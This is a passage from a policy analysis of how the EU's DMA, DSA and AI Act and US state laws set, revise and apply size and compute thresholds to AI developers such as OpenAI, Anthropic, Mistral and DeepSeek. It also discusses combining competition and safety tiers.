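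Even with more staff, the Commission would have to designate models one at a time under the AI Act, because a decision about one model does not automatically apply to the next one that the same developer trains from scratch. If the Commission took as long as it did over AWS and Azure, a developer with a six-month release cycle would always release its next model before the Commission had decided on the last one. A designation below the threshold should therefore also cover the developer's later models of similar or greater ability, until the developer shows that they are weaker.

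### How Marketplace left the tier

On 23 April 2025, Meta's Marketplace became the first service that the European Commission removed from a DMA designation. Meta had requested the removal 414 days earlier, on 5 March 2024, two days before its gatekeeper duties began. It argued that it had taken measures to remove business users and keep Marketplace for sales between consumers. The Commission removed Marketplace after finding that it had fewer than 10,000 active business users in 2024. It did not need to consider Meta's other argument, that Marketplace was too small overall to be an important gateway.

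Meta left the tier by changing its Marketplace service. This may look like evasion, but the change removed the reason for the duties, since a marketplace without business users has no businesses to exploit. Small traders who had sold through Marketplace lost a sales channel, which is a drawback of letting companies leave this way.

The same tactic would be less acceptable under an AI law. A chatbot provider that capped its service at 44 million users would still have almost as much influence on the public as a designated service, and its model would be just as useful to criminals. An exit rule should release a provider only if the fall in the number reflects less harm.

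The DSA makes it harder for a service to leave the top tier than to enter it. A service can qualify on a six-month average, but the Commission ends a designation only if the service has stayed below the threshold for an uninterrupted year. The duties then continue for another four months. Stripchat, a pornographic site, lost its designation in May 2025 after staying below 45 million users for the required period. On the same day, the Commission opened an investigation into whether Stripchat had broken the rules while it was designated, so a company that shrinks below the threshold remains responsible for its past conduct.

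The delay prevents a service near the threshold from moving in and out of the tier every few months. The US state laws have no such buffer for revenue. A developer that earned USD 520 million in 2026 and USD 480 million in 2027 would leave California's upper tier on 1 January 2028, even though its models would still be in use. A rule like the DSA's would keep it in the tier for longer. For AI, requiring two years below the threshold before release from the tier would be safer than requiring one.

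Under the AI Act, a provider can ask the Commission to reassess a model that the Commission has designated by decision, though the Commission does not have to do so. According to the European Commission, the provider must wait at least six months after the designation and give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

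A model's training compute never falls and its abilities do not usually fade, so it is not obvious what would be a good reason to release it from designation. But the world around it can change. If software companies have fixed all the flaws a model can find, it poses less of a cyber risk than it did at first. Biological risk is less likely to decline this way, because defences such as vaccines take much longer to develop. A provider could also withdraw the model, though this achieves little if it has published the weights. The Commission should look for changes like these when it reassesses a model.

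### Who can change each number

Releasing models from the rules one at a time is impractical if a threshold has become wrong for dozens of them. The laws differ a lot in how easy their thresholds are to change.

| Number | Who can change it | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| DMA: EUR 7.5 billion turnover, EUR 75 billion market value, 45 million end users, 10,000 business users | European Parliament and Council | New legislation, which the Commission must propose; the Commission can update only the counting method |
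| DSA: 45 million users | Commission | A delegated act that keeps the figure at a tenth of the EU's population |
| AI Act: 10^25 FLOP | Commission | A delegated act, which the Parliament or the Council can block |
| California: 10^26 operations, USD 500 million revenue | State legislature | A new statute, with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology |

The DSA's rule is the most predictable. The EU had about 447 million people in 2020, so the population would have to reach roughly 469 million, or fall to 425 million, before the Commission had to adjust the threshold. The population was about 450 million in 2025, so companies can rely on the 45 million figure for years. But the Commission can adjust the figure only for changes in population. It could not lower the threshold even if research showed that a service with 20 million users could do as much damage to an election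 as one with 45 million.

The DMA has no formula for updating its financial thresholds, and the Commission cannot change them on its own, so inflation and rising share prices gradually make them easier to reach. This has done little harm so far, because a company must also meet the user thresholds or be judged important despite missing them. The effect would be greater for a safety tier that relied on a fixed sum of money.

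The AI Act gives the Commission the most discretion. Article 51 directs it to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, given developments such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The Parliament and the Council have three months to object and can extend that period by another three. The Commission can therefore change the thresholds in well under a year. There has been disagreement since at least 2025 about whether it should.

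### The dispute over 10^25 FLOP

By February 2025 critics were arguing that better efficiency, distillation and reinforcement learning had undermined the compute threshold, as LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) records. Proposals included more use of qualitative criteria and rules aimed at developers, but there were doubts about whether the Commission had enough resources to apply them.

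France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, together with a rebuttal mechanism. The Commission planned to tell member states in September 2025 what it intended to do, and preferred to keep the question separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital law.

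Epoch's list suggests who would benefit from a higher threshold. Mistral, a French company, is the only EU developer on the list. Epoch puts Mistral Large at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and Mistral Large 2 at 2.1 × 10^25, both low-precision estimates. Both models would have fallen below a threshold of 3 × 10^25. Of the 25 listed models with a numerical estimate, 11 would have stayed above it. Only two, Claude Opus 4 and Grok-3, would have stayed above a threshold of 10^26, and the estimate for Opus 4 is speculative.

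The main argument for a higher threshold is that too many models will otherwise fall into the tier. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. With its present staff, the AI Office's safety unit would then have three to eight models per employee. Developers will have withdrawn some of these models by then, but those with published weights may stay in circulation indefinitely.

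Raising the threshold once would help only temporarily. In its middle scenario, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, assuming that the compute used in the largest training runs keeps growing 4.6-fold a year. The 2030 figure ranges from 61 to 528 depending on how optimistic the assumptions about investment are. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP suggests that the number above that line may grow more slowly than in the middle scenario, but a fixed threshold would last only if that growth were very slow.

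Efficiency pulls in the opposite direction. Legislators settled on 10^25 in December 2023. If training efficiency doubles every 16 months, it has doubled 2.25 times in the three years since then, and a model with the abilities of a 10^25 FLOP model from 2023 now requires only

10^25 ÷ 2^2.25 = 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

If the aim is to keep covering the same abilities, the threshold should fall to about a fifth of its present level. But if the aim is to cover models in the same position relative to the largest training runs, and those runs have grown at Epoch's rate, it should rise to

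10^25 × 4.6^3 = 9.7 × 10^26 FLOP.

The two answers differ by a factor of more than 400. Technical evidence cannot settle which to use, because they rest on different views of what the tier is for. The Act's comparison with the most advanced models supports the higher figure, while the aim of preventing catastrophic harm supports the lower one.

A relative threshold would avoid repeated revisions. Epoch's middle projection has only 11 notable models within a tenth of the largest training run in 2030, compared with 235 above 10^26 FLOP. That would keep the tier small, but a developer could not calculate its own position without knowing how much compute its competitors had used. One laboratory's enormous training run could also release most of the others from their duties at once.

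The Commission has not yet chosen. In February 2026 an internal note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). In April the Commission still had not committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). The amendments to the Act that took effect in July left the threshold unchanged. Uuk's summary of the November meeting of the AI Board, where member states advise on the Act, mentions no new proposal. The board expects to meet again in early March 2027.

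The same internal note gave low priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, which may matter more than the delay over the threshold. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, models between the old and new thresholds would no longer fall under the presumption. Any dangerous models in that range would stay in the tier only if the Commission designated them individually, using criteria it had not clarified and a power it had apparently never used.

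It would be safer to build up that power before raising the threshold. Meanwhile, the Commission could relieve providers of plainly ordinary models by granting the Act's exception quickly and publishing its reasons, so that providers of similar models could rely on them. A provider would still have to notify the Commission and show its test results, but this costs far less than meeting the full set of duties. Routine exemptions for models below 3 × 10^25 FLOP would give the Commission good evidence for a modest increase, though repeated findings of dangerous abilities in models of that size would be equally good evidence against one.

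## Running today's AI developers through each test

Applying the thresholds to current developers shows how much the choice of measure matters. Five of the seven developers are real: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, the French company Mistral, and the Chinese company DeepSeek, which publishes its models' weights. The other two, a well-funded laboratory without a product and a small firm that adapts other companies' models, are invented because companies of their kind disclose very little. Currency conversions assume USD 1.15 to the euro.

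### Company figures at the end of 2026

OpenAI's worldwide revenue was USD 3.7 billion in 2024 and USD 13.07 billion in 2025, according to Garfinkle's (2026) *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*. The figures come from leaked audited accounts that Where's Your Ed At first published in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. Sacra, an investor research site, puts revenue at USD 5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and USD 6.7 billion in the second. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports USD 10 billion for the third quarter, which brings the nine-month total to USD 22.4 billion.

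OpenAI's sales were running at about USD 50 billion a year at the end of November, the same rate as two months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). If that rate lasts through December, the fourth quarter will add USD 12.5 billion, bringing the year's total to about USD 35 billion.

OpenAI is not listed on a stock exchange, so its value is less certain. PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) implies a valuation of USD 852 billion in mid-2026, based on 4.8 points for business quality at USD 177.5 billion per point. OpenAI's latest target for a private valuation is USD 1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026), but no one has paid that price. The company spent about USD 19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, according to Particle.news'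 *Leaked Audited OpenAI 2025 Financials Show $13.07B Revenue and $38.5B Loss*.

Anthropic now has higher revenue than OpenAI, although the two companies may record sales through cloud partners differently. Anthropic's revenue was USD 16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*) and USD 17 billion in the third quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), for a nine-month total of USD 33.3 billion.

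Anthropic's IPO price valued the company at USD 1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). The company has also signed deals committing it to spend USD 70 billion on computing and infrastructure over the next 12 months (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*).

Google's parent, Alphabet, had more than USD 400 billion in revenue in 2025 and is already a gatekeeper. Mistral is far smaller. Investors valued it at EUR 11.7 billion in September 2025, when the chip-machine maker ASML led a funding round. DeepSeek's finances are mostly unknown, but its technical report on the V3 model, from December 2024, gives enough detail to calculate training compute. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, the main training run took

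6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

The invented laboratory from the earlier example has no revenue, spends USD 600 million a year and has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Such a company could easily find investors. Its valuation here is USD 32 billion, the same as investors gave Safe Superintelligence in April 2025, before that company had released a product. OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024.

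The small firm has EUR 6 million in sales and 3,000 users at insurance companies. It uses 10^21 FLOP to fine-tune an open-weight model that another company trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Developer | Revenue | Valuation | Monthly EU users | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | USD 13.07 billion (2025); USD 22.4 billion (January to September 2026) | About USD 852 billion (mid-2026) | 185.6 million for ChatGPT search (April to September 2026); whole chatbot unknown | Unknown for current models |
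| Anthropic | USD 33.3 billion (January to September 2026) | USD 1.5 trillion (November 2026) | Unknown | Most 2026 models below 10^26 FLOP; the largest probably above |
| Google | More than USD 400 billion (Alphabet, 2025) | Far above EUR 75 billion | 364 million for Google Search (August 2026 listing); Gemini unknown | Unknown for current models |
| Mistral | Unknown | EUR 11.7 billion (September 2025) | Unknown | About 2.1 × 10^25 for Mistral Large 2 (2024); newer models unknown |
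| DeepSeek | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | About 3.3 × 10^24 for V3 (2024); newer models unknown |
| Laboratory without a product (invented) | None | USD 32 billion | None | 2 × 10^26 |
| Small adapter (invented) | EUR 6 million | EUR 30 million | 3,000 | 10^21 for fine-tuning |

### OpenAI under the Digital Markets Act

ChatGPT is already in the DSA's upper tier, but OpenAI is not a gatekeeper under the DMA, as PPC Land noted on the day of the DSA designation. The following calculation assumes that ChatGPT's search function counts as a search engine under the DMA too, and that OpenAI's financial year is the calendar year.

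OpenAI fails the turnover test, which requires EUR 7.5 billion from the EU in each of the last three financial years. Its revenue from the entire world in 2024 was only about EUR 3.2 billion, so it makes no difference where its customers were. In 2025 it earned about EUR 11.4 billion worldwide, and the EU would have had to supply

7.5 ÷ 11.4 = 66 percent

of that, which is very unlikely for an American company. For 2026 the necessary share drops to about 25 percent of an estimated EUR 30 billion. OpenAI might reach that, but Anthropic's sales suggest otherwise. Only about a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, and the EU's part must be smaller still (Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026)). The first three years in which OpenAI could plausibly pass are therefore 2026 to 2028, so turnover could not support a presumption before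 2029.

OpenAI's EU turnover is hard to find. OpenAI Ireland's *Abridged Financial Statements* for 2024 omit turnover because the subsidiary qualifies as a small company under Irish law. Its full accounts would probably not show what European customers pay either. The subsidiary charges its parent for its costs plus a margin, and it records customer contracts "on a net basis" because it acts as an agent. The amounts owed to it rose from EUR 0.3 million at the end of 2023 to EUR 127.6 million a year later, but year-end balances are a poor guide to annual sales. The Commission would need OpenAI's own breakdown of sales by customer location.

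The DMA accepts market value instead of turnover, and OpenAI passes that test. Its valuation of USD 852 billion is about EUR 740 billion, almost ten times the threshold. Even after an 80 percent cut to allow for preferred shares and market swings, the valuation would be almost twice the threshold. OpenAI also offers ChatGPT in far more than three member states.

The next test is the number of users. OpenAI reports 185.6 million monthly users of ChatGPT search. It calculated this figure only for the DSA, and the DMA's counting rules might produce a different one, but the figure would have to be more than three-quarters lower to fall below the DMA's threshold. OpenAI would also need 10,000 business users. Indexed websites count as business users, so any service that searches the whole web should have enough.

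The presumption of an entrenched position takes the longest to establish because the service must reach both user thresholds in three consecutive financial years. OpenAI publishes six-month averages that don't match calendar years, but they are enough to determine whether the service met the thresholds in 2025 and 2026.

ChatGPT search did not qualify in 2024. OpenAI launched it on 31 October that year and reported only 11.2 million monthly users for its search features around that time.

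For 2025, Travel Tomorrow quotes OpenAI's average of 120.4 million users for the six months to 30 September. Even if nobody had used the service during the other six months, the average for the year would have been

(6 × 120.4) ÷ 12 = 60.2 million.

For 2026, the same calculation with the latest figure gives a minimum of

(6 × 185.6) ÷ 12 = 92.8 million.

The true averages must be higher. According to Search Engine Journal, the service had 159.1 million users in the six months to 31 March 2026.

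OpenAI therefore passes the user test for 2025 and 2026 but must pass it for a third year. If ChatGPT search stays above 45 million users in 2027, the presumption can first apply at the start of 2028. OpenAI would have until about the end of February to notify the Commission, which would then have 45 working days, until early May, to decide. The duties would start in November 2028, four years after ChatGPT search launched and 22 months after the DSA's extra duties begin to apply to ChatGPT.

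The presumption might apply sooner, from January 2027, if the Commission classed the whole chatbot as a virtual assistant, because the relevant years could then be 2024 to 2026. That would require 45 million users of the chatbot in 2024, a figure OpenAI has not published. It would also require 10,000 outside developers offering software or functions through ChatGPT in each year, which is much harder than having 10,000 companies in a search index.

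The Commission could also investigate without waiting for the third year. An investigation opened on 1 January 2027 would end in late August if it took as long as the one into iPadOS, and in January 2028 if it took as long as those into AWS and Azure. That would be three to eight months sooner than a designation in May 2028, a modest gain given that the Commission would have to prove OpenAI's importance to businesses without a presumption.

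### Results for the seven developers

The table applies each threshold to the figures above. The US column refers to the upper tier in California, New York and Illinois, and the last column uses Ball and Ramakrishnan's illustrative figure of USD 1 billion a year. "Probably" means the developer has not published the number needed to confirm the result.

| Developer | DMA numbers | DSA: 45 million users | AI Act: more than 10^25 FLOP | US: more than 10^26 FLOP and USD 500 million revenue | Research spending above USD 1 billion |
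|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Not before 2028 as a search engine | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Anthropic | Not before 2028 as a search engine | Unknown | Almost certainly | Probably | Almost certainly |
| Google | Yes, through Search and other services | Yes, through Search and other services | Almost certainly | Probably | Yes |
| Mistral | No | Unknown | Probably | Not on the known estimates | Unknown |
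| DeepSeek | Not before 2028 as a search engine | Unknown | No for V3; newer models unknown | No for V3; newer models unknown | Unknown |
| Laboratory without a product | No | No | Yes | No; lower tier only | No |
| Small adapter | No | No | No | No | No |

Google is the only one of the seven that meets the DMA's numerical thresholds today. It was designated for products such as Search and Android, which were dominant long before Gemini existed, not for its AI models. If Alphabet sold its AI laboratory, the new company would start with no designated services under the DMA, even though its models would be just as capable.

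Anthropic is the most surprising case. It is worth USD 1.5 trillion and had USD 17 billion in sales in a single quarter, yet training compute is the only EU test that clearly places it in a tier. One reason is that Claude gained web search in 2025, so it could not have three full years of user numbers as a search engine before 2028. The other is that Anthropic sells mainly to businesses. Eastmoney reports that subscriptions brought in less than 20 percent of its 2025 revenue, while about 47 percent of sales came through distribution partners such as Amazon and Google.

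Many of those businesses may find it hard to replace Claude, which is the kind of dependence the DMA is meant to address. But the DMA's user test requires 45 million end users as well as business customers. Treating Anthropic's sale of model access as cloud computing would not change this, since AWS and Azure did not meet that number either. The Commission would have to investigate Anthropic individually, as it did with those two services.

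Anthropic is also a customer of gatekeepers. Rijo reports that it owes at least USD 269 billion for computing to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also resell its models. A competition authority might reasonably conclude that Anthropic needs protection from those companies as much as its own customers need protection from it. That is a separate question from whether its models need testing for biological or cyber risks.

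Only a capability test places the laboratory without a product in any tier, and the same is probably true of Mistral. The laboratory has trained a model with 20 times the EU's compute threshold but has no users, so even a trillion-euro valuation would not make it a gatekeeper. A research-spending trigger would not cover it either. Mistral's valuation would have to rise more than sixfold to reach the DMA's threshold. Its EU user numbers are unknown, but a popular chatbot could take it over the DSA's threshold even if its models stayed the same.

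None of the seven developers is in a tier solely because of its market position. Companies that are in a tier for that reason alone tend to be in other industries. Booking, a travel company, is a gatekeeper under the DMA, and the Commission designated Reddit and Roblox under the DSA on the same day as ChatGPT. PPC Land reports that Reddit has 57.2 million monthly EU users and Roblox has 46.6 million.

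If only clear and probable results count, the AI Act's compute threshold covers five of the seven developers, the DSA's user threshold covers two, and the DMA's numerical thresholds cover one. The US combination and the spending trigger both cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The proportions mean little because the seven are not a random sample. But the identical results for the last two triggers show that a revenue test and a research spending test are hard to distinguish among today's leaders, which have high levels of both.

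The lists should converge over time for the largest companies. If Claude has 45 million search users in the EU, the DSA's threshold will cover the same three developers as the two financial triggers, and by 2028 the DMA's thresholds might too. Drafters who test a trigger only on the best-known laboratories, and not on Mistral, DeepSeek or the laboratory without a product, could therefore wrongly conclude that any large number will do.

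Even a company that ends up in every tier can enter them years apart, as OpenAI's history shows. If all these thresholds had existed since 2022, OpenAI would have passed the EU compute threshold in August of that year, when it finished training GPT-4 using about 2 × 10^25 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. Its 2024 sales would have met the revenue part of the US test by January 2025 at the latest. ChatGPT search passed 45 million users in about April 2025, but it cannot complete the DMA's three years until the end of 2027, more than five years after OpenAI would have passed the compute threshold.

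The small adapter stays out of every tier and would have to use far more compute to enter one. Under the European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, a company that modifies another developer's model counts as the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For the firm's base model, a third is about 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP, several thousand times what the firm uses. At the earlier rate of USD 14 million per 10^25 FLOP, that much compute would cost about USD 9 million, more than the firm's yearly sales.

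### Results that depend on uncertain figures

The financial results for the largest developers are secure. OpenAI's 2025 research spending was 19 times the USD 1 billion trigger, so disputes over what counts as advanced AI research would hardly matter. Anthropic's USD 70 billion commitment covers serving customers as well as research, but research would need to account for only

1 ÷ 70 = 1.4 percent

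of it to exceed a trigger that includes planned spending. A different exchange rate would not change any result either, except perhaps OpenAI's EU turnover in 2026.

Mistral's classification is much less certain. If Epoch's estimate for Mistral Large 2 were too high by a factor of 2.2, the average error of its benchmark method, the model's training compute would be about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU threshold. Mistral's newer models may have used far more compute, in which case the uncertainty about Mistral Large 2 would hardly matter. Whether the company belongs in the US upper tier depends on both the compute used for those newer models and its revenue.

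DeepSeek's result could also change with one training run. V3 used about a third of the compute that triggers the EU presumption, so a successor trained with slightly more than three times as much would cross the threshold. Without such a model, DeepSeek would not fall into any compute-based tier, although anyone can download its weights and remove any safeguards.

The most useful missing figure for applying EU platform law to Anthropic is the number of people who use Claude's search features. If the Commission classifies Claude as a search engine, Anthropic will have to publish that number, however small. For the US upper tier, the open question is whether Anthropic's largest models were trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

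OpenAI and Google easily exceed the US test's USD 500 million revenue threshold, but without compute figures for their current models, outsiders cannot confirm that they meet its compute threshold.

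## Combining a safety tier with a competition tier

No single number measures both market power and danger, so a drafter who wants to address both has to combine tests and decide which duties each one triggers. *Opening duties*, such as interoperability and data transfer, help rivals compete and customers leave. *Safety duties*, such as testing, incident reporting and protection against theft, make a model less likely to cause serious harm.

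### Four designs

The table applies four possible designs to Alphabet, Booking and the invented laboratory that has a frontier model but no product.

| Design | Who is caught | Who escapes | What a company near the line would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| One market-size gate for all duties | Alphabet and Booking | The laboratory | Cap its user numbers, or sell through a larger company |
| Capability gate with a revenue floor | Alphabet | Booking; the laboratory escapes the upper tier | Hold down whichever number is cheaper to control |
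| Either test is enough, with one set of duties | Alphabet, Booking and the laboratory | Companies below both lines | Very little, because it would have to stay below both |
| Two tiers with separate duties | Alphabet in both tiers, Booking in the competition tier, the laboratory in the safety tier | Companies below both lines | Hold down one number, which removes only one set of duties |

A single market-size threshold is the simplest design to run because one designation determines all of a company's duties. But Booking would have to test for biological weapons risk, while a laboratory with a dangerous model and few customers would have no duties at all. A company near the threshold could also avoid designation without making its model safer, for example by selling it only through a large cloud provider. The provider would then have the customers and therefore the duties, but it did not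 train the model and may lack the records it needs to assess the risks.

California, New York and Illinois combine a capability gate with a revenue floor, so a company can stay out of the upper tier by controlling either number. Suppose the tier's duties cost USD 20 million a year and the company keeps 40 cents of every extra dollar of sales. To pay for crossing the line, it needs additional sales of

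20 ÷ 0.4 = USD 50 million.

A company with revenue of USD 500 million would therefore make less profit if it grew to USD 530 million than if it didn't grow. A laboratory whose sales double every year would ignore this, but one with steady sales might delay a large contract until the next calendar year. Legislators could remove most of the incentive to delay by phasing in the duties as revenue rises from, say, USD 500 million to USD 1 billion.

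Companies find it much harder to avoid the rules if meeting either test is enough to trigger them. The Council's draft AI Act of November 2023 worked this way for models, using compute or business users. A developer that trained with less compute would still have been covered if it had many business customers. This is a good way to combine two measures of the same thing, such as training compute and research spending, which both indicate how close a developer is to the frontier. It works badly for a measure of danger and a measure of market power, because one list of duties then has to suit both kinds of company. The laboratory would have an interoperability duty for a product it does not have, and Booking would compete with AI developers for the few qualified evaluators. Legislators would probably respond to complaints from both by cutting the list down to duties that neither strongly opposes.

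With two tiers, a company has only the duties attached to the triggers it meets. Anthropic would have to test its models even if its consumer audience stayed small permanently. However, each tier still has the gaps in its own trigger. DeepSeek's V3, for example, would escape the safety tier unless a regulator could designate models below the compute threshold. Two tiers also require two kinds of expertise and can impose conflicting demands on a company. Regulators can reduce these problems by sharing work, but cooperation would not bring a laboratory with few users under a rule triggered only by market size.

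### How EU law already links its tiers

The EU has something close to separate competition and safety tiers in the DMA and the AI Act. The DSA lies between them because it requires risk assessment but bases that requirement on a service's reach.

Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, the DSA's risk-management rules apply to an AI model embedded in a designated very large platform or search engine. The provider is then presumed to have met the corresponding duties in the AI Act, unless significant systemic risks that the DSA does not cover emerge and are identified in the model.

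This presumption saves a social network from assessing the same recommendation system twice for its effects on elections. It is much less suitable for biological weapons or loss of control, which the DSA's list of risks does not name. The exception for risks outside the DSA should preserve the AI Act's duties for those dangers, but only if somebody identifies them, and a provider that used the presumption to skip the AI Act's tests would be less likely to find them. The presumption is in a recital, which is not binding, so a provider whose model exceeds the compute threshold would be unwise to skip the tests on that basis.

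The 2026 amendments concern a different question, namely who supervises AI *systems*, the finished products that companies build on models. The Commission was already the only enforcer of the rules for general-purpose models. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) rewrote Article 75 so that the Commission's AI Office alone also supervises AI systems in two situations:

- The same company or corporate group developed both the system and the general-purpose model behind it. There are exceptions, including critical infrastructure and the administration of justice.
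- The system is a designated very large platform or search engine, or forms part of one.

A DSA user count can therefore decide who supervises an AI product. Suppose an online marketplace builds a shopping assistant on another company's model. While the marketplace has 44 million users, a national authority supervises the assistant. If the marketplace grows to 46 million users and the Commission designates it, supervision passes to the AI Office, but the assistant's duties under the AI Act stay the same. ChatGPT's designation made less difference to who supervises it under the AI Act, because OpenAI develops both the chatbot and its models, which normally brings ChatGPT under the AI Office anyway.

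The new rule can also split supervision of one product. If the marketplace bought a finished assistant from a supplier, the AI Office would supervise the supplier. National authorities would still supervise the marketplace, which would be only a *deployer*, the Act's term for an organisation that uses an AI system.

The AI Office can inspect premises, demand access to the systems in its remit and impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of a company's average daily income or turnover. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, if that is the system's purpose or its provider has not taken reasonable precautions. The AI Office enforces that ban against the provider of a chatbot inside a designated social network, such as Grok inside X.

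A recital to the amendments calls the DSA's risk assessments, mitigation measures and audits the "first point of entry" for assessing AI inside these services. The AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards. This approach is easier to defend than the presumption in recital 118, because supervisors start with the platform's own assessment but don't have to accept it as proof of compliance.

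The same recital allows supervisors to use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. If a DSA audit found that a chatbot gave usable advice on attacking a power grid, the AI Office might have to gather the evidence again. The restriction protects companies' rights of defence, but it is a poor fit for urgent dangers. An AI law with two tiers could let regulators use each other's findings to open an investigation but require fresh evidence for a fine.

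The DMA is less closely connected to AI safety law. Its High-Level Group coordinates regulators whose work overlaps with the DMA, and the group's AI subgroup produced a joint paper on those overlaps in December 2025. According to the European Commission, the group represents regulators of telecommunications, data protection, competition, consumer protection and media. None of them specialises in catastrophic risk from AI, so the AI Office would need a seat before the group could settle disputes between the DMA's openness duties and safety duties.

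### What designation has done to markets

A competition tier is worth adding to an AI law only if it helps reduce concentration. The fullest evidence on whether the DMA does this comes from the Commission's 2026 review, which left generative AI off the list of core platform services. The review covers only about two years of compliance, and many of its figures come from gatekeepers or from companies that benefit from the rules.

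The most quoted results come from choice screens, which Apple and Alphabet now show to many users. These screens list browsers or search engines in random order and ask the user to pick a default. The European Commission reports that new users of the small browser Aloha rose by 250 percent, and that Firefox's daily users on iPhones doubled in Germany and France. Both figures come from the browser makers, and Aloha's dates from April 2024, a month after the duty began. Even a lasting increase of this kind can leave a market highly concentrated. For example, if a browser doubles its share from 1 to 2 percent, 98 percent of people still use other browsers.

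The Digital Markets Act's data rules have had mixed results. About 40 companies have connected to the tools that let people move their data out of gatekeepers' services, and thousands of people have downloaded their own data, but gatekeepers have hundreds of millions of users. Far more people have used their right to stop a gatekeeper from combining their data across services. For some gatekeepers, more than 45 percent of users refuse consent, and in some situations up to 90 percent do. Refusals on that scale reduce the data advantage that helps keep gatekeepers in place.

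Google's attempt to share search data with rivals went worse. Rival search engines were interested, but by April 2026 the dataset Google offered had seen no meaningful uptake. They wanted a broader dataset, better terms and anonymisation that left the data more useful. The Commission responded to these complaints with its July order on search data.

Apple's App Store used to be the only source of ordinary apps on iPhones and iPads. At least five other stores have opened since the DMA's duties began, including the Epic Games Store and AltStore. Epic reported that the share of people who gave up while installing its store fell from 65 to 25 percent after Apple simplified the process in July 2025. This is good evidence that enforcement can remove an obstacle, but it does not show how much business moved away from Apple. The Commission admits that public data on user numbers are hard to obtain.

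Interoperability requests show how much the outcome depends on a gatekeeper's cooperation. Apple received 102 requests from developers between May and December 2025, and its 2026 compliance report lists solutions for 22. Alphabet had received more than 50 public requests and had released no solution for any of them. Two start-ups, BirdyChat and Haiket, launched services in November 2025 that can exchange messages with WhatsApp.

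Duties to open a platform to rivals can also move power from one large company to another. To comply with the ban on favouring its own services, Google gave more space in its search results to comparison and booking sites, some of which are gatekeepers themselves. Trade associations told the Commission that some retailers lost 40 to 50 percent of their unpaid search traffic, and that small hospitality businesses lost 20 to 30 percent of their web traffic or direct sales. These figures are the associations' own claims, but the mechanism is plausible, since a traveller who no longer sees a hotel's website near the top of the results may book through an intermediary.

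According to the European Commission's *DMA Review*, a question-and-answer page on the findings, hotels can now offer better deals outside Booking.com, which has led to lower prices. Some hotel associations say hotels still face similar restrictions in practice, including penalties from ranking algorithms.

The evidence shows that designation has changed gatekeepers' conduct and helped some new companies enter, but not that concentration has fallen. Any fall would also be hard to attribute to the DMA. Google Search's most visible new rival in this period was ChatGPT, whose growth probably had little to do with choice screens or a dataset that hardly anyone used.

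The Commission concluded that the DMA is "fit for purpose" and that changing it would be premature. It argues that ordinary competition cases would have taken much longer to achieve the same results. BEUC, the European Consumer Organisation, agrees that consumers already have more choice. Open Markets Institute Europe, an anti-monopoly group, also welcomes the results so far but calls the review a missed opportunity. It wants the Commission to designate the dominant AI assistants immediately and to investigate whether foundation (general-purpose) models need their own category. It also says that fear of American retaliation has reportedly delayed decisions. If so, the DMA's modest effects so far may be due partly to weak enforcement, and better-written duties alone may not be enough.

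### Where openness and safety pull apart

Duties to give others access to a powerful company's technology can conflict with safety duties, which often require the company to restrict access. The conflict is sharpest over a model's weights. Some respondents to the DMA consultation wanted gatekeepers to share model parameters, whereas the AI Act requires the provider of a model in its upper tier to protect it against theft.

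Every company that receives the weights is another place from which a thief can steal them. If each holder has a 1 percent chance of losing them in a year, and these chances are independent, a developer that shares them with 20 rivals raises the risk of at least one theft from 1 percent to

1 − 0.99^21 = 19 percent.

Anyone who receives a model could train it to ignore its safeguards. That risk may be acceptable for the sake of more competition when the model is weak, but not when it can give expert-level help with a biological weapon, and no competition law should require developers to share such a model.

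Access through an API is easier to reconcile with safety because the weights stay with the developer, which can monitor requests and cut off a customer. Open Markets Institute Europe wants the DMA to address discriminatory API terms and restrictions on access to models. Suppose a developer has a model that is very good at finding software flaws, and offers it to 50 vetted security companies but refuses a competitor. The developer may be acting prudently, or it may be using safety as an excuse to keep the best tool for itself.

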